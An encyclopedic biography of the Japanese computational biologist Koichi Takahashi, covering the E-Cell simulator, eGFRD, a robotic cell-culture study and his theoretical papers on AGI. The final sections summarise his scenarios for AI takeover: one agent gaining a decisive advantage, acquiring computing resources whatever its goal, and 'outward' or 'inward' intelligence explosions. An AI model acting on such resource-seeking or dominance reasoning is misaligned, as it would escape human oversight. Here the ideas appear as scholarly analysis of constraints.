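# Koichi Takahashi: from cell simulation to AI alignment in Japan

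## Education at Keio and the E-Cell simulator, 1996–2004

Koichi Takahashi is a Japanese computational biologist who directs the Laboratory for Biologically Inspired Computing at RIKEN, Japan's national institute for the natural sciences. He also chairs the AI Alignment Network (ALIGN), a Japanese non-profit. AI alignment means making AI systems act in accordance with human intentions and values. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can handle the full range of cognitive tasks that humans can. Takahashi began his scientific career by trying to simulate an entire living cell. He came to AGI and alignment from cell biology, and helped organise alignment research in Japan.

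Much of what is known about who had which idea in that project comes from Takahashi himself. *20th Anniversary of the E-Cell Project* (Takahashi, Naito and Sano, 2015), published in a Keio University journal, is an insiders' account. Papers and records from the time agree with it on most points and differ on a few. Several early papers spell Takahashi's first name Kouichi, and Japan's national grants database (NII, *Takahashi Koichi*) lists both spellings under a single researcher number.

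### From a genome to a prototype

In 1995 The Institute for Genomic Research (TIGR), in the United States, published the complete genome of *Mycoplasma genitalium*, a bacterium with the smallest genome then known for a self-sufficient cell. The genome is 580,000 base pairs long, or about 150 kilobytes of data. Masaru Tomita, an associate professor at Keio who had trained in AI at Carnegie Mellon University, was astonished that it was so small and had the idea of simulating the whole organism. Takahashi and colleagues therefore date the project to 1995. The E-Cell Project's own web history, *What is E-Cell System?*, gives the date as 1996, when the work started.

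Takahashi joined Tomita's laboratory in April 1996 as a third-year undergraduate. The students first divided up the bacterium's roughly 480 genes and compiled a database of what biologists knew about each. In October several of them began writing rival prototypes of a simulator. Some focused on how fast the cell grows, others on gene expression, the process of making RNA and protein from genes. Tomita goaded Takahashi into writing one too.

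After reading about genetics and enzyme kinetics, Takahashi gave the group his answer in a talk on 15 November. He proposed to start from metabolism, modelling both the speed of each enzyme's reaction and the control of the genes that encode the enzymes. He also proposed writing a general-purpose cell simulator in C++. The second proposal lasted longer because the laboratory could later use the simulator on other cells. On 29 December he circulated an alpha version of about 3,500 lines. Ryo Matsushima, another third-year student, was its first user, and Kenta Hashimoto, a fourth-year, later named it the Electronic Cell System, or E-Cell System. The web history gives the same dates and line count, but it is weak independent confirmation because it comes from the same group.

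The program was object-oriented, built from self-contained units called objects that each combine data with the operations that act on it. Takahashi started with two kinds of object. A Substance object represents one molecular species and stores its quantity. A Reactor object represents one reaction, computes its rate from the relevant quantities and updates them. By March 1997, after discussions with Hashimoto and Thomas Shimizu, a master's student, Takahashi had added a third kind, System, which represents a compartment of the cell, either a physical one such as the cytoplasm or a purely functional grouping.

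Consider an enzyme that converts one sugar into another. The enzyme and the two sugars are three Substances, one Reactor connects them, and all four objects belong to the System for the cytoplasm. For many enzymes the Reactor uses the Michaelis–Menten equation,

v = Vmax[S] / ([S] + Km),

where v is the speed of the reaction, [S] the concentration of the starting sugar, Vmax the top speed and Km the concentration at which the enzyme works at half that speed. The program multiplies v by a short time step, takes that amount from the first sugar and adds it to the second. It does the same for every other Reactor and moves on to the next step. Genes fit the same scheme, since copying a gene into messenger RNA is a series of reactions that use up some molecules and produce others. So does transport: glucose outside the cell and glucose inside are two Substances, and a Reactor turns the one into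 the other.

### The 127-gene cell

In August and September 1997, Tomita and eight students rented apartments in Baltimore for six weeks to finish a cell model near TIGR's offices in Rockville, Maryland. The students were Takahashi, Hashimoto, Shimizu, Katsuyuki Yugi, Yuri Matsuzaki, Fumihiko Miyoshi, Kanako Saito and Sakura Tanida. Yugi, then a third-year student, had worked on the display that showed the activity of all the genes at a glance, which became popular at demonstrations.

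With advice from Clyde Hutchison, TIGR's *Mycoplasma* specialist, they selected 120 of the bacterium's genes and added seven that the model needed and the bacterium appeared to lack. Takahashi and colleagues later recalled borrowing the seven from *E. coli* and other model organisms. *E-CELL*, the group's first paper on the cell, by Tomita, Hashimoto and colleagues, lists two from *E. coli* and five from no specific organism. The difference is small, but it means that more of the cell was invented than the later account suggests.

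The virtual cell took up glucose, broke it down to lactate and gained ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. It also built membrane lipids from glycerol and fatty acids. Its proteins constantly decayed, so it had to keep making new ones to stay "alive". It could not copy its DNA, divide or respond to signals. It also could not live in any natural environment, because it had no structural proteins and depended on constant acidity and an outside supply of every amino acid and nucleotide. The retrospective by Takahashi and colleagues misleadingly includes amino-acid synthesis among the cell's pathways, whereas Tomita and colleagues wrote that they were still modelling it.

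The group then ran experiments on the model. When they removed all the glucose, ATP rose briefly before it collapsed. This happened because a cell consumes ATP in the early steps of breaking down glucose and produces a larger amount in the later ones. Without fresh glucose, the early steps stopped first, while the later steps continued to produce ATP from glucose that was already partly broken down. Once the ATP ran out, the cell could no longer make messenger RNA, and the existing stock decayed.

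*Bioinformatics* published the full account in 1999. Tomita was first author, Hashimoto second and Takahashi third, and J. Craig Venter of TIGR and Hutchison were the last two. *Science* ran a commentary on the project that year, and *Nature* featured it among the grand challenges for the coming century. Takahashi and colleagues reported that the paper had been cited about 800 times by February 2015. The project attracted attention at least partly for its goal, since the simulated cell itself was a demonstration.

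### Simulating with unmeasured rates

Each enzyme in such a model needs values for constants like Vmax and Km, and in the 1990s many of these had not been measured. The group estimated the missing values and found that raising or lowering a single constant tenfold seldom changed the cell's qualitative behaviour. The model can show the brief rise in ATP even when some estimates are wrong, because the rise follows mainly from the order of the reactions. A simulation like this can also test whether a given list of genes and reactions could sustain a cell. If the virtual cell runs out of a molecule it needs, either the list is incomplete or one of the assumed rates is badly wrong.

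Quantities and timings are less reliable. The number of seconds the cell survives without glucose, for example, depends directly on the rates, so if the rates are guesses, the number is too. The tenfold test does not remove this problem, because it applied to one constant at a time and many could be wrong together. Fitting the unknown constants to observed behaviour helps only in part. When the starting material is scarce, the Michaelis–Menten equation reduces to v ≈ (Vmax/Km)[S], so observations in that range determine only the ratio of the two constants. Any pair with that ratio fits equally well, but different pairs give different predictions when the material is plentiful.

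Another weakness of the 127-gene cell was that it was hypothetical, so its behavior could not be checked against laboratory results. Tomita and colleagues knew this and planned a model of the real *M. genitalium*. They meant to compare its predicted growth on different media with laboratory cultures, and its predicted response to the loss of a gene with TIGR's gene-disruption experiments.

From 1998, members of the laboratory turned to modelling real cells and parts of cells. One early choice was the human red blood cell, which has no nucleus and makes no new protein, so there is little to model besides metabolism. Yugi, Yoichi Nakayama and others built a model with 58 enzymes and 117 metabolites of the mitochondrion, the energy-producing compartment of animal and plant cells. They also developed a method for reactions with missing rate data, which uses the measured behaviour of neighbouring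 enzymes to estimate how the whole network changes over time. Takahashi and colleagues acknowledged in 2015 that obtaining the parameters by experiment was still an open problem.

### Public releases and a shared model format

Takahashi finished his master's degree at Keio around March 2000, by his own account, which fits the normal timetable for someone in the third year of university in 1996. By then the design of E-Cell 1 was largely settled. The project released a ready-to-run version online on 2 March 2000 and the source code, under an open-source licence, on 13 October. Naota Ishikawa produced E-Cell 2, a version for Windows. In *E-CELL*, a conference abstract from this period, Takahashi was already announcing a version 3 with a redesigned simulation engine and appealing for outside developers.

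Other groups were also writing simulators, and a model built for one would not run in another. In late 1999 and 2000, Hiroaki Kitano and John Doyle brought the developers together at the California Institute of Technology, and the E-Cell group was among those invited. The meetings led to the Systems Biology Markup Language (SBML), a common file format for models of biochemical networks that became the de facto standard in the field. Hucka and co-workers, who were building software to link the simulators, listed E-Cell in a paper as one of the seven tools they wanted to connect first. Takahashi and colleagues write that some of E-Cell 1's ideas went into SBML itself, though this is their own assessment.

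### Seven requirements and E-Cell 3

As a doctoral student, Takahashi asked what a cell biology simulator would have to do. According to the retrospective, his seven requirements come from *Computational challenges in cell simulation* (Takahashi, Yugi and colleagues, 2002), a paper in a computing journal.

| Requirement | Purpose | Version that met it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Several algorithms in one simulation | Processes in a cell differ in kind | E-Cell 3 |
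| 2. Several timescales in one simulation | Processes in a cell differ in speed | E-Cell 3 |
| 3. Object-oriented models | To represent complex molecules and structures | E-Cell 1 |
| 4. Object-oriented simulation | To keep that structure while the model runs | E-Cell 1 |
| 5. Real-time interaction | To let users intervene in a running model | E-Cell 1 |
| 6. Changing model structure | For events such as cell division | Left for E-Cell 4 |
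| 7. Space | To represent where molecules are and how they diffuse | Left for E-Cell 4 |

The division slightly oversimplifies the first two rows. E-Cell 1 already allowed a different calculation method and time step for each compartment. But metabolism and gene expression constantly share molecules, often within one compartment, so setting the method and time step by compartment was too coarse.

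Metabolism involves very large numbers of small molecules, so a modeller can treat their concentrations as continuous quantities and compute them with differential equations. Gene expression may depend on a handful of molecules, whose count changes by whole numbers at random moments. If these changes occur at an average rate of *a* per second, a program can draw the waiting time until the next one as −ln(*u*)/*a*, where *u* is a random number between 0 and 1. The difficulty was to let both kinds of process change the same cell without contradiction.

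Takahashi solved this by treating every update, of either kind, as an event in a single queue. Each process has its own time step and a due time for its next update. The software picks the process that is due first, moves the simulation to that moment, and calculates the other quantities at that point, including those that are changing smoothly. The process then makes its update. Any process whose speed depends on the result recalculates from there, and the software adds the new due times to the queue.

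The third of these operations was the hard one, and help came from astronomy. Toshikazu Ebisuzaki, a collaborator at RIKEN, told him about Hermite integration, which astronomers use to simulate bodies that attract one another by gravity, each moving on its own time step. Takahashi remembers realising at dawn one day how to join it to an event queue, a combination that programmers did not normally use. A Hermite polynomial is a curve that matches both the value and the rate of change of a quantity at each end of a step. In the standard cubic form, for a step of length h that starts at time t₀, with s = (t − t₀)/h,

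x(t) = (1 − 3s² + 2s³)x₀ + (3s² − 2s³)x₁ + h(s − 2s² + s³)v₀ + h(s³ − s²)v₁,

where x₀ and x₁ are the values at the two ends and v₀ and v₁ the rates of change. With such a curve the software can read off a concentration at any moment between two updates.

In this example with invented numbers, metabolism updates every second, and each enzyme molecule makes 50 product molecules per second. Gene expression adds one enzyme molecule at random moments, on average once every two seconds. The first random draw is u = 0.522, so the first addition happens at 1.3 seconds.

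| Time (s) | Event | Enzymes | Product | New rate (per s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Start | 10 | 1,000 | 500 |
| 1.0 | Metabolism updates | 10 | 1,500 | 500 |
| 1.3 | Gene expression adds an enzyme | 11 | 1,650 | 550 |
| 2.3 | Metabolism updates | 11 | 2,200 | 550 |

At 1.3 seconds, the metabolic process is partway through a step. The software records the product count at that moment, 1,650, adds the new enzyme and restarts the step at the new rate. If both processes shared a one-second clock, the enzyme would take effect only at 2.0 seconds, and the product count at 2.3 seconds would be 35 molecules too low. A shared clock with a one-millisecond step, the default in E-Cell 1, would avoid that error but require 2,300 updates instead of three.

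This design was the subject of his doctoral thesis, *A multi-algorithm, multi-timescale cell biology simulation* (Takahashi and Tomita, 2004), which the national catalogue lists under both his name and his professor's. The catalogue dates his Keio doctorate to 3 March 2004. E-Cell 3 came out the same year, with code from many other students and staff. One of its early uses was a model of how *E. coli* responds to heat, which combined random, discrete reactions with continuous ones.

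The group later compared E-Cell 3 with nine other tools of its time in Tomita's final report on a research grant, *システムバイオロジーのためのモデリング・シミュレーション環境の構築* ("Building a modelling and simulation environment for systems biology"). E-Cell 3 had seven of the eleven features they looked for, and no other tool had more than four. The group was, however, assessing its own software for its own funder, against a list it had drawn up. It gave E-Cell 3 only a middling mark for ease of use, because the software was better suited to people who could program than to laboratory biologists.

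E-Cell 3 also still had no general way to represent space, so a molecule produced anywhere in a compartment was immediately available throughout it. This is often good enough for metabolism, whose molecules are small, fast and abundant. It can give wrong results for signalling, the chains of protein reactions by which a cell responds to its surroundings, because the outcome may depend on which molecules are close together. Takahashi worked on this problem after his doctorate, first in California and then at RIKEN, in the work that led to E-Cell 4.

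## Molecular simulation and laboratory robots at RIKEN

### Signalling and the need to follow single molecules

After his doctorate, Takahashi went to the Molecular Sciences Institute in Berkeley, California, an independent non-profit that the biologist Sydney Brenner had founded in 1996. Its director, Roger Brent, led a large project to model how yeast cells respond to a pheromone. At first Takahashi was a visiting researcher and travelled between Berkeley and a teaching post at Keio. In October 2005 the Human Frontier Science Program, an international research funder, made him one of its first cross-disciplinary fellows, and he was then based in Berkeley for three years.

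Signalling was the last major kind of biochemistry that the E-Cell software could not handle well. One obstacle, Takahashi and colleagues recall in their history of the project, was that about 20 kinds of protein in the yeast pathway can form more than 100,000 different complexes, too many to list one by one. Larry Lok's group at the institute wrote Moleculizer, a program that works instead from a few rules about which proteins can bind, and Nathan Addy added the technique to E-Cell 3.

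Takahashi worked on the other obstacle, E-Cell 3's treatment of each compartment as a well-stirred mixture. In a real cell, two proteins that have just separated are still side by side and may meet again before either meets anything else. An average concentration leaves this out, so the simulation has to track the position of each molecule.

### How eGFRD jumps from event to event

A straightforward way to simulate individual molecules is Brownian dynamics, which repeatedly moves every molecule a tiny random distance and checks for collisions. The steps must be much smaller than a protein, which is about 5 nanometres across, so the computer spends most of its time moving molecules through empty space.

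Thomas Shimizu, Takahashi's former colleague on E-Cell 1, gave him an unpublished paper about a faster method called Green's Function Reaction Dynamics. The paper came from Pieter Rein ten Wolde's group at AMOLF, a physics institute in Amsterdam. Takahashi visited ten Wolde, and together they developed an enhanced version, eGFRD. Takahashi worked on the code for several years, which he remembers as a grey struggle, and it was ready around 2008.

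Given a diffusing particle's starting point, a Green's function gives the probability of finding it at any place at a later time. Mathematicians can calculate this function exactly for one particle, or for two that may react, but not for larger groups. The original method therefore moved all the molecules together, in time steps so short that each molecule could meet at most one other. Every molecule had to be updated as often as the pair that needed the shortest step. The method also left a small error, because molecules occasionally travel further than it allows for.

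In eGFRD each molecule, or each close pair, has its own imaginary sphere that no other molecule may enter. For a single molecule at the centre, the probability that it is still inside after a time t is

S(t) = 2 Σ (−1)ⁿ⁺¹ exp(−n²π²Dt/a²), summed over n = 1, 2, 3, …,

where D is the molecule's diffusion constant and a the distance it must travel to reach the edge. The program draws a random number u between 0 and 1, solves S(t) = u to get an exit time, and puts the molecule at a random point on the edge. The average exit time is a²/6D. If D is 1 square micrometre per second and a is 100 nanometres, that is 1.7 milliseconds, which the program covers in one jump. Brownian dynamics with steps of half a nanometre would need about 40,000 steps.

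For a pair, the program replaces the two positions with the separation between the molecules and a weighted average of their positions. These two quantities diffuse independently, so it can solve for each separately. The reaction enters as a condition at the distance σ at which the molecules touch:

4πσ²Dᵣ ∂p/∂r = kₐp at r = σ.

Here p is the probability density for the separation r, Dᵣ is the sum of the two diffusion constants, and kₐ is the rate at which touching molecules react. The left side is the flow of probability into the contact surface, so the equation makes the pair react at the right rate when the molecules touch. The program draws a time from the solutions for each possible event: the two react, they drift apart, the pair as a whole reaches its boundary, or one of them changes by itself. The earliest is the pair's next event.

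All these events go into a single queue, as in E-Cell 3. The program carries out the earliest one and draws new spheres for the molecules involved. If a neighbour's sphere is in the way, the program "bursts" it, samples the neighbour's position at that moment and draws a new sphere around the neighbour. It does not update any other molecules. It uses Brownian dynamics only for clusters of molecules that are too close together to have their own spheres.

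*eGFRD in all dimensions* (2017), by Sokolowski, Paijmans, Takahashi and colleagues, extended the method to membranes and filaments. At low densities it ran up to 1,000 times faster than optimised Brownian dynamics. Much of that gain depends on empty space, because crowding shrinks the spheres and shortens the jumps. The developers call eGFRD exact, but this refers to the mathematical model, which treats proteins as featureless spheres and leaves out their real shapes and binding sites.

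### Rebinding in the MAPK pathway

The first major application was to the mitogen-activated protein kinase (MAPK) pathway, which helps control whether cells divide, specialise or die. The pathway is a chain of three kinases, enzymes that attach phosphate groups to other proteins. Each kinase activates the next by attaching two phosphates, and enzymes called phosphatases remove the phosphates.

Biochemists call a kinase distributive if it releases its target between adding the first phosphate and the second, and processive if it stays bound for both. A distributive kinase has to find the target twice, so the amount of fully activated target can rise with the square of the kinase concentration, and doubling the kinase can produce up to four times the output. This makes the pathway respond more like a switch. When enzymes are scarce, the pathway can be bistable, meaning it can settle in either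 an on or an off state under the same conditions, depending on where it started.

Takahashi, Tănase-Nicola and ten Wolde (2009) tested whether these predictions still hold when a simulation tracks the positions of molecules. Their paper, *Spatio-temporal correlations can drastically change the response of a MAPK pathway*, appeared in *PNAS* in 2010. They simulated one layer of the chain in a cube one micrometre wide, with 60 enzyme molecules and either 120 or 300 targets. Every enzyme was distributive. They varied the speed of diffusion and the recovery time, during which an enzyme stays inactive after releasing a target. A kinase may need this time to replace ADP with ATP. They compared the results with those of the standard equations for a well-stirred mixture.

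The difference came from rebinding. An enzyme that has just attached the first phosphate is still next to its target. If it recovers at once, the probability that the two bind again before they drift apart for good is

P = 1 / (1 + 4πDᵣσ/kₐ).

With the study's rate for the second phosphate, the formula gives about 43% when both molecules diffuse at 1 square micrometre per second and about 93% when they diffuse at 0.06. The formula does not include the enzyme concentration. Rebinding therefore removes the second search, which caused the squared response, so a distributive enzyme behaves like a processive one.

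The simulated response was about as steep as the standard equations predicted when the recovery time was 10 milliseconds, but with a recovery time of one microsecond and slow diffusion, it flattened towards that of a processive enzyme. In the runs with 300 targets, the standard equations predicted bistability at every recovery time, but the simulation showed it only above about 100 microseconds. Raising all the concentrations more than tenfold restored bistability. Slower diffusion could also make the pathway respond faster, because it kept enzyme and target together for the second phosphate. But it also delayed their first encounter, so the response was fastest at an intermediate rate of diffusion.

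Whether this happens in a living cell depends on the recovery time, which to the researchers' knowledge nobody had measured for MAPK enzymes. At typical rates of protein diffusion, the probability of rebinding falls below 10% once recovery takes more than 10 milliseconds. Experiments on a different kinase had pointed to a recovery time of about 100 milliseconds, long enough to protect the switch. But the model left out the crowding inside cells, which Takahashi and colleagues expected to make rebinding more likely. They predicted that an enzyme could be distributive in a test tube and processive in a cell. *Processive phosphorylation of ERK MAP kinase in mammalian cells*, published in *PNAS* in 2011, provided supporting evidence and introduced the term "quasi-processive" for how ERK gains its phosphates under such crowding.

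### The RIKEN team and E-Cell 4

In October 2008 Takahashi moved to RIKEN's Yokohama campus and founded the Biochemical Simulation Research Team. Makoto Taiji, a RIKEN researcher, had invited him to join a computational biology project for a planned supercomputer, later named K. The team became part of RIKEN's Advanced Science Institute and in 2011 joined the new Quantitative Biology Center in Osaka. By 2022 it had become the Laboratory for Biologically Inspired Computing, part of the Center for Biosystems Dynamics Research, and it is now based in Kobe.

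RIKEN's *Simulating the cell, one molecule at a time* (2010), a press release, presented the MAPK study as a first step towards simulating whole cells at the level of molecules. The software for this, E-Cell 4, came out in 2018. Takahashi set its basic concept and Kazunari Kaizu led the development. E-Cell 4 lets modellers choose a method to suit the problem, such as eGFRD or Spatiocyte. Satya Arjunan created Spatiocyte at Keio. It moves molecules between the points of a fine grid and quickly handles complicated cell structures. A version for the K computer simulated signalling in a space the size of a mammalian cell. The team also wrote Scopyon, a program that computes what a fluorescence microscope would show of a simulated cell, so that researchers can compare the simulation directly with an experiment.

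Progress toward a predictive model of a whole cell has been slower. In 2015 Takahashi and colleagues hoped to predict before the end of the decade how *E. coli* that had become resistant to one drug would respond to others. RIKEN's account of the laboratory's work, which includes a staff list from April 2025, describes the simulation tools but doesn't mention such a model.

### A robot that searches for a cell recipe

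The laboratory also began to automate experiments. RIKEN says this was a response to poor reproducibility, because written protocols leave out much of what skilled experimenters do and other people struggle to repeat their results. The best-known outcome is *Robotic search for optimal cell culture in regenerative medicine*, a 2022 robot study by Kanda, Tsuzuki and colleagues. Koichi Takahashi was one of its senior authors. Masayo Takahashi, another author, is a different person.

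The starting material was induced pluripotent stem (iPS) cells, which are adult cells reprogrammed so that they can turn into other types. The aim was to turn them into retinal pigment epithelium, a layer of cells that supports the retina, for use in transplants. The process takes about 40 days and is easy to spoil. A two-armed humanoid robot, LabDroid Maholo, did the delicate handling.

First the team copied the usual human protocol onto the robot. It ran without errors, but the yield was poor, probably because the written steps did not capture every human movement. The researchers then chose seven settings to vary:

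- the dose and duration of a chemical that prepares the stem cells
- the time in trypsin, an enzyme that loosens cells from the dish, the force of the pipetting that detaches them and the area it covers
- the timing of two later treatments, one with a serum substitute and one with three chemicals.

These settings allowed about 200 million combinations, and the robot could test 48 per round. Software chose them by Bayesian optimisation. From the results so far, it predicts a score μ for every untested combination, with an uncertainty s. It then calculates how much each combination can be expected to improve on the best score so far, f:

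EI = (μ − f)Φ(z) + sφ(z), with z = (μ − f)/s,

where Φ and φ are the cumulative probability and the density of the standard normal distribution. Suppose the best score so far is 0.80. A combination with a predicted score of 0.78 and an uncertainty of 0.02 has an expected improvement of 0.002. One with a predicted score of only 0.70 but an uncertainty of 0.15 has 0.023, so the software prefers it. To fill a round, the software picks the combination with the highest value, marks down similar ones so that the choices spread out, and picks again.

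The score was the share of the dish that pigmented cells covered, since the cells turn brown as they become retinal pigment epithelium.

| Stage | What the robot tested | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Human protocol | Six trypsin times, eight wells each | Averages from 0.33 to 0.44 |
| Round 1 | 47 valid wells | Best 0.86 |
| Round 2 | 48 wells | Best 0.83 |
| Round 3 | 48 wells | Best 0.91, with 26 others above 0.83 |
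| Retest | Top five conditions and the original, three wells each | 0.71 to 0.81, against 0.43 for the original |

The three rounds covered 143 conditions in 111 days, and the whole project, including the first trial and the retest, took 185 days. The headline improvement of 88% is the increase from the original score of 0.43 to the best retest average of 0.81. The other four retested conditions improved on the original by 65% to 84%, and the differences among the five were not statistically significant. None matched the 0.91 from round 3, as expected, because that was the highest of 48 noisy scores. The search had already found a score of 0.86 in round 1, and the later rounds mainly increased the share of high scores. The robot did not run a comparison series with randomly chosen conditions, so the study cannot show how much of the gain came from the software's choices.

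Kanda and colleagues call the search autonomous, and the software did choose the conditions that the robot carried out, but people selected the protocol, the seven settings, their ranges and the score. People also grew the stem cells for the first week, prepared the reagents and loaded the robot for each operation. They photographed the dishes with an ordinary digital camera, purified the finished cells and ran the biological tests. In the *eLife* commentary *Implementing robotics and artificial intelligence*, Sebastian (2022) called the work one of the best examples of its kind but noted that the platform still needed improvement before it could run from end to end.

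The study shows that a machine can improve a slow, delicate biological procedure in few attempts, even when each attempt takes more than a month. The purified cells also had the marker genes and secreted proteins of retinal pigment epithelium, so the software had not merely found conditions that produced a brown colour. However, finding good settings for a known procedure, when people have already decided what counts as good, is only one part of science. The system did not propose a hypothesis or explain why the better conditions worked. The study also used a single line of stem cells, and Kanda and colleagues warn that the same setup may not be optimal for other procedures.

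In his slides *Building an AI Safety Research Ecosystem in Japan*, Takahashi (2024) dated the paper to 2020, but *eLife* published it on 28 June 2022.

### AGIS and his posts in 2026

In 2026 Takahashi is still Team Director of the Laboratory for Biologically Inspired Computing. His 2024 slides also list him as a project professor at Keio, where he is affiliated with the Graduate School of Media and Governance. In the May talk *AIロボット駆動科学とAGI* ("AI-robot-driven science and AGI"), Takahashi (2026) says he is also representative director of the AI-Robot-Driven Science Initiative and project director in RIKEN's Advanced General Intelligence for Science Program (AGIS). He defines AI-robot-driven science as joining the steps of experimental science into one cycle and speeding it up. He also helps organise workshops for the Nobel Turing Challenge, which aims to develop an AI that can make Nobel-class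 discoveries on its own by 2050.

RIKEN's *Advanced General Intelligence for Science Program (AGIS)* says the program aims to build AI agents and foundation models (large general-purpose AI models) for scientific research. AGIS began in 2023, according to RIKEN (2026), and has worked with American national laboratories including Argonne and Oak Ridge. Taiji, who had recruited Takahashi to RIKEN, directs the program. It has projects for the life sciences, materials science and supercomputing, and Takahashi directs a fourth, on shared infrastructure and technology.

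According to RIKEN's *Organization Chart*, that project is meant to build a system in which several AI agents work together on everything from forming a hypothesis to testing it, while laboratory robots carry out the experiments and supply data to train the models further. Takahashi personally leads the work on robots, and Yoshitaka Ushiku leads the work on a general model for research. The plan goes well beyond the iPS cell study, in which people supplied the question and the measure of success. RIKEN has not yet reported an experiment in which the whole cycle ran.

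## Brain-inspired AI and his theoretical work on AGI

### From automated science to AGI

Alongside the laboratory's experiments, Takahashi wrote about automating science as a whole. In June 2016, Watabe, Tsuzuki, Kaizu and Takahashi presented *Accelerating Science by Artificial Intelligence* at the annual conference of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence. In his May 2026 talk, Takahashi cites this paper beside his "central hypothesis" that people can automate the steps of research as one integrated process and so build a machine that produces non-trivial scientific knowledge on its own. His reasons for trying are that building such a machine would help people understand how science works and would make research faster.

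Takahashi also uses a scale of autonomy for such machines, which a RIKEN strategy office first drew up. The robot that searched for a cell recipe is at level 2, where a machine looks for the best solution by experiment. A level 3 machine generates hypotheses in a fixed format, and a level 4 machine, the goal of RIKEN's AGIS program, generates them in any form. A level 5 machine plans research. Only a level 6 machine chooses the purpose of the research, and Takahashi applies the term AGI in its original sense only to this level.

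Other Japanese researchers hoped to reach AGI through neuroscience. *The Whole Brain Architecture Initiative* (2016), a book chapter, describes a non-profit of that name (WBAI), founded in August 2015 to support research on human-like AI through the study of the brain's overall architecture. Its chair, Hiroshi Yamakawa, also directed the AI laboratory of the media company Dwango, according to a biography from BCCI, the Bulgarian chamber of commerce. Yamakawa (2021) explains in *The whole brain architecture approach* that developers can combine machine learning and other mechanisms in far too many ways to try them all. The brain is a working example of general intelligence, so WBAI narrows the search to designs that resemble it. In 2021 the University of Tokyo announced that Yamakawa had standardised a data format for this purpose. The format describes the brain's anatomy at a chosen level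 of detail and assigns a computational function to each part, which gives programmers a specification to work from.

Takahashi had ties to this circle. He thanked Yamakawa for technical advice on his first major paper about AGI, and a government project on whole-brain simulation and brain-based AI partly funded the paper. OIST's *WCCI 2024 Open Forum on AI Governance* (2024), the programme of an event in Yokohama, lists him as an expert committee member of SIG-AGI, the AGI group of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence. According to SIG-AGI (2026), the group dates from 2015 and Yamakawa chairs it. Takahashi is not among its four other named officers. His own theoretical papers are about the limits and tendencies of intelligent machines, whether or not they resemble a brain.

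### Four scenarios and six constraints

In June 2018, *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (Takahashi, 2018) set out four possible long-term outcomes of AI development. The society's journal published a revised version that November, and Takahashi (2023) released an English translation. He says his purpose is to find the points where these futures diverge, not to predict which will happen.

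| Scenario | What happens | What leads there |
|---|---|---|
| Upper-bound | Machines stay below human level and need human instructions | People cannot design autonomous machines, or machines that improve themselves enough to become autonomous |
| Ecosystem | Many agents depend on one another, and nobody can practically shut them down | Machines become autonomous, but technical limits stop any of them from dominating |
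| Multipolar | Several powerful agents coexist, though one might still take over | Domination is technically possible, but treaties, politics or rivalry prevent it |
| Singleton | One agent gains a decisive strategic advantage | One agent overcomes every constraint |

Takahashi took the singleton and multipolar scenarios from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), and he credits Yamakawa for the ecosystem scenario. In the 2018 abstract he called it the "ecological" scenario. His own contribution is mainly the analysis of six constraints that decide between the four:

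- autonomy, the ability to cope with varied and unexpected situations without instructions
- self-improvement, the ability to design a better version of oneself with the same computing power
- thermodynamic efficiency, the amount of computation that a given amount of energy allows
- physical infrastructure, the time it takes to develop better hardware
- relative advantage, the difficulty of staying ahead of other agents
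- locality, the delay in communicating over distance.

The first two separate the upper-bound scenario from the rest. The other four determine whether any agent could dominate, and so separate the ecosystem scenario from the multipolar and singleton scenarios. Takahashi suggests that whether the outcome is multipolar or a singleton may depend on whether designers can limit an agent's tendency to acquire resources. An agent has a reason to acquire computers and sensors whatever its goal, because they help it predict the world.

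A singleton could arise in two ways. In an "outward" intelligence explosion, an agent takes control of most of the world's computing resources. It then has to overcome its rivals and the delays of a widely distributed system. In an "inward" explosion, an agent repeatedly improves its own hardware and so widens a small initial lead.

### Energy, hardware and distance

The energy constraint comes from Landauer's principle. Erasing one bit of information releases at least k_BT ln 2 of heat, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant and T the absolute temperature. At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, this is 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Takahashi compares it with the brain, which he takes to perform about 10¹⁶ calculations per second on 10 watts:

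10 W ÷ 10¹⁶ per second = 10⁻¹⁵ joules per calculation.

He estimates that a computer erases between N and N log N bits in one arithmetic operation with a precision of N bits. For N = 10, he puts the minimum energy loss at roughly 10⁻¹⁸ joules, but his formula gives only about 10⁻¹⁹ joules even at the upper end of the range (10 × log₂10 ≈ 33 bits, at 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit). The brain therefore uses about 10,000 times the minimum for each calculation, rather than the 1,000 times his figure implies.

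Correcting the error strengthens his case that physics permits a machine to match the brain on similar power. His conclusion would also hold if the figures for the brain were far off. If the brain performed 100 times as many calculations as he assumed, each one would still use 100 times the minimum energy.

Takahashi also concludes that conventional computers would need a great deal of energy to go far beyond human performance. This is true of current hardware, but not because of Landauer's principle. In a worked example in a follow-up paper, *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, Takahashi and Hayashi (2026) assume that AI training chips perform 2.5 × 10¹¹ operations per joule. If one such operation counts as one brain calculation, matching the brain takes 40 kilowatts, 4,000 times what the brain uses. At the theoretical minimum it would take one milliwatt, so 10 watts could run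 10,000 brain equivalents. Landauer's principle is therefore a weak obstacle to a singleton. The practical obstacle is inefficient hardware, which engineers can improve.

However, there is also a limit to how fast hardware can improve. New devices may rely on physical effects that nobody has yet measured, and an agent has to wait for the experiments to run. Simulation may not help, because simulating an unfamiliar effect requires computing at a finer level of detail than the effect itself, which is usually slower than real time.

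The speed of light limits how far an agent can spread out. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so an agent that must react within a millisecond cannot wait for an answer from a computer more than 150 kilometres away. It could place copies of itself around the world, but the copies would have to keep their information consistent. Takahashi cites a computer science theorem that a distributed system cannot stay both consistent and available when its network breaks. He considers the light-speed limit much harder to escape than the energy limit, since reversible computers, which erase no information, might avoid Landauer's limit.

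### Returns to prediction

Takahashi argues that when agents have similar physical resources, the important advantage is the ability to predict what the others will do. He claims that more computing power generally brings only a logarithmic return. An agent would then need exponentially more computing power than its rivals to be sure of beating them, which makes a singleton unlikely.

He bases the claim on the fact that the computation needed for many problems grows polynomially or exponentially with their size. But only the exponential problems give a logarithmic return. If a problem with n variables takes 2ⁿ steps, a computer that can perform C steps can handle n = log₂C variables, so a million times more computing power adds only about 20 variables. If the problem takes n² steps, the same increase lets the computer handle a thousand times as many variables.

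The resources needed for some predictions do grow exponentially. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors multiply at a steady rate, so each extra day of forecast requires several times more precision. A rival's behaviour might be as hard to predict, or it might have regularities that make it easy to predict. Takahashi does not show which is more common.

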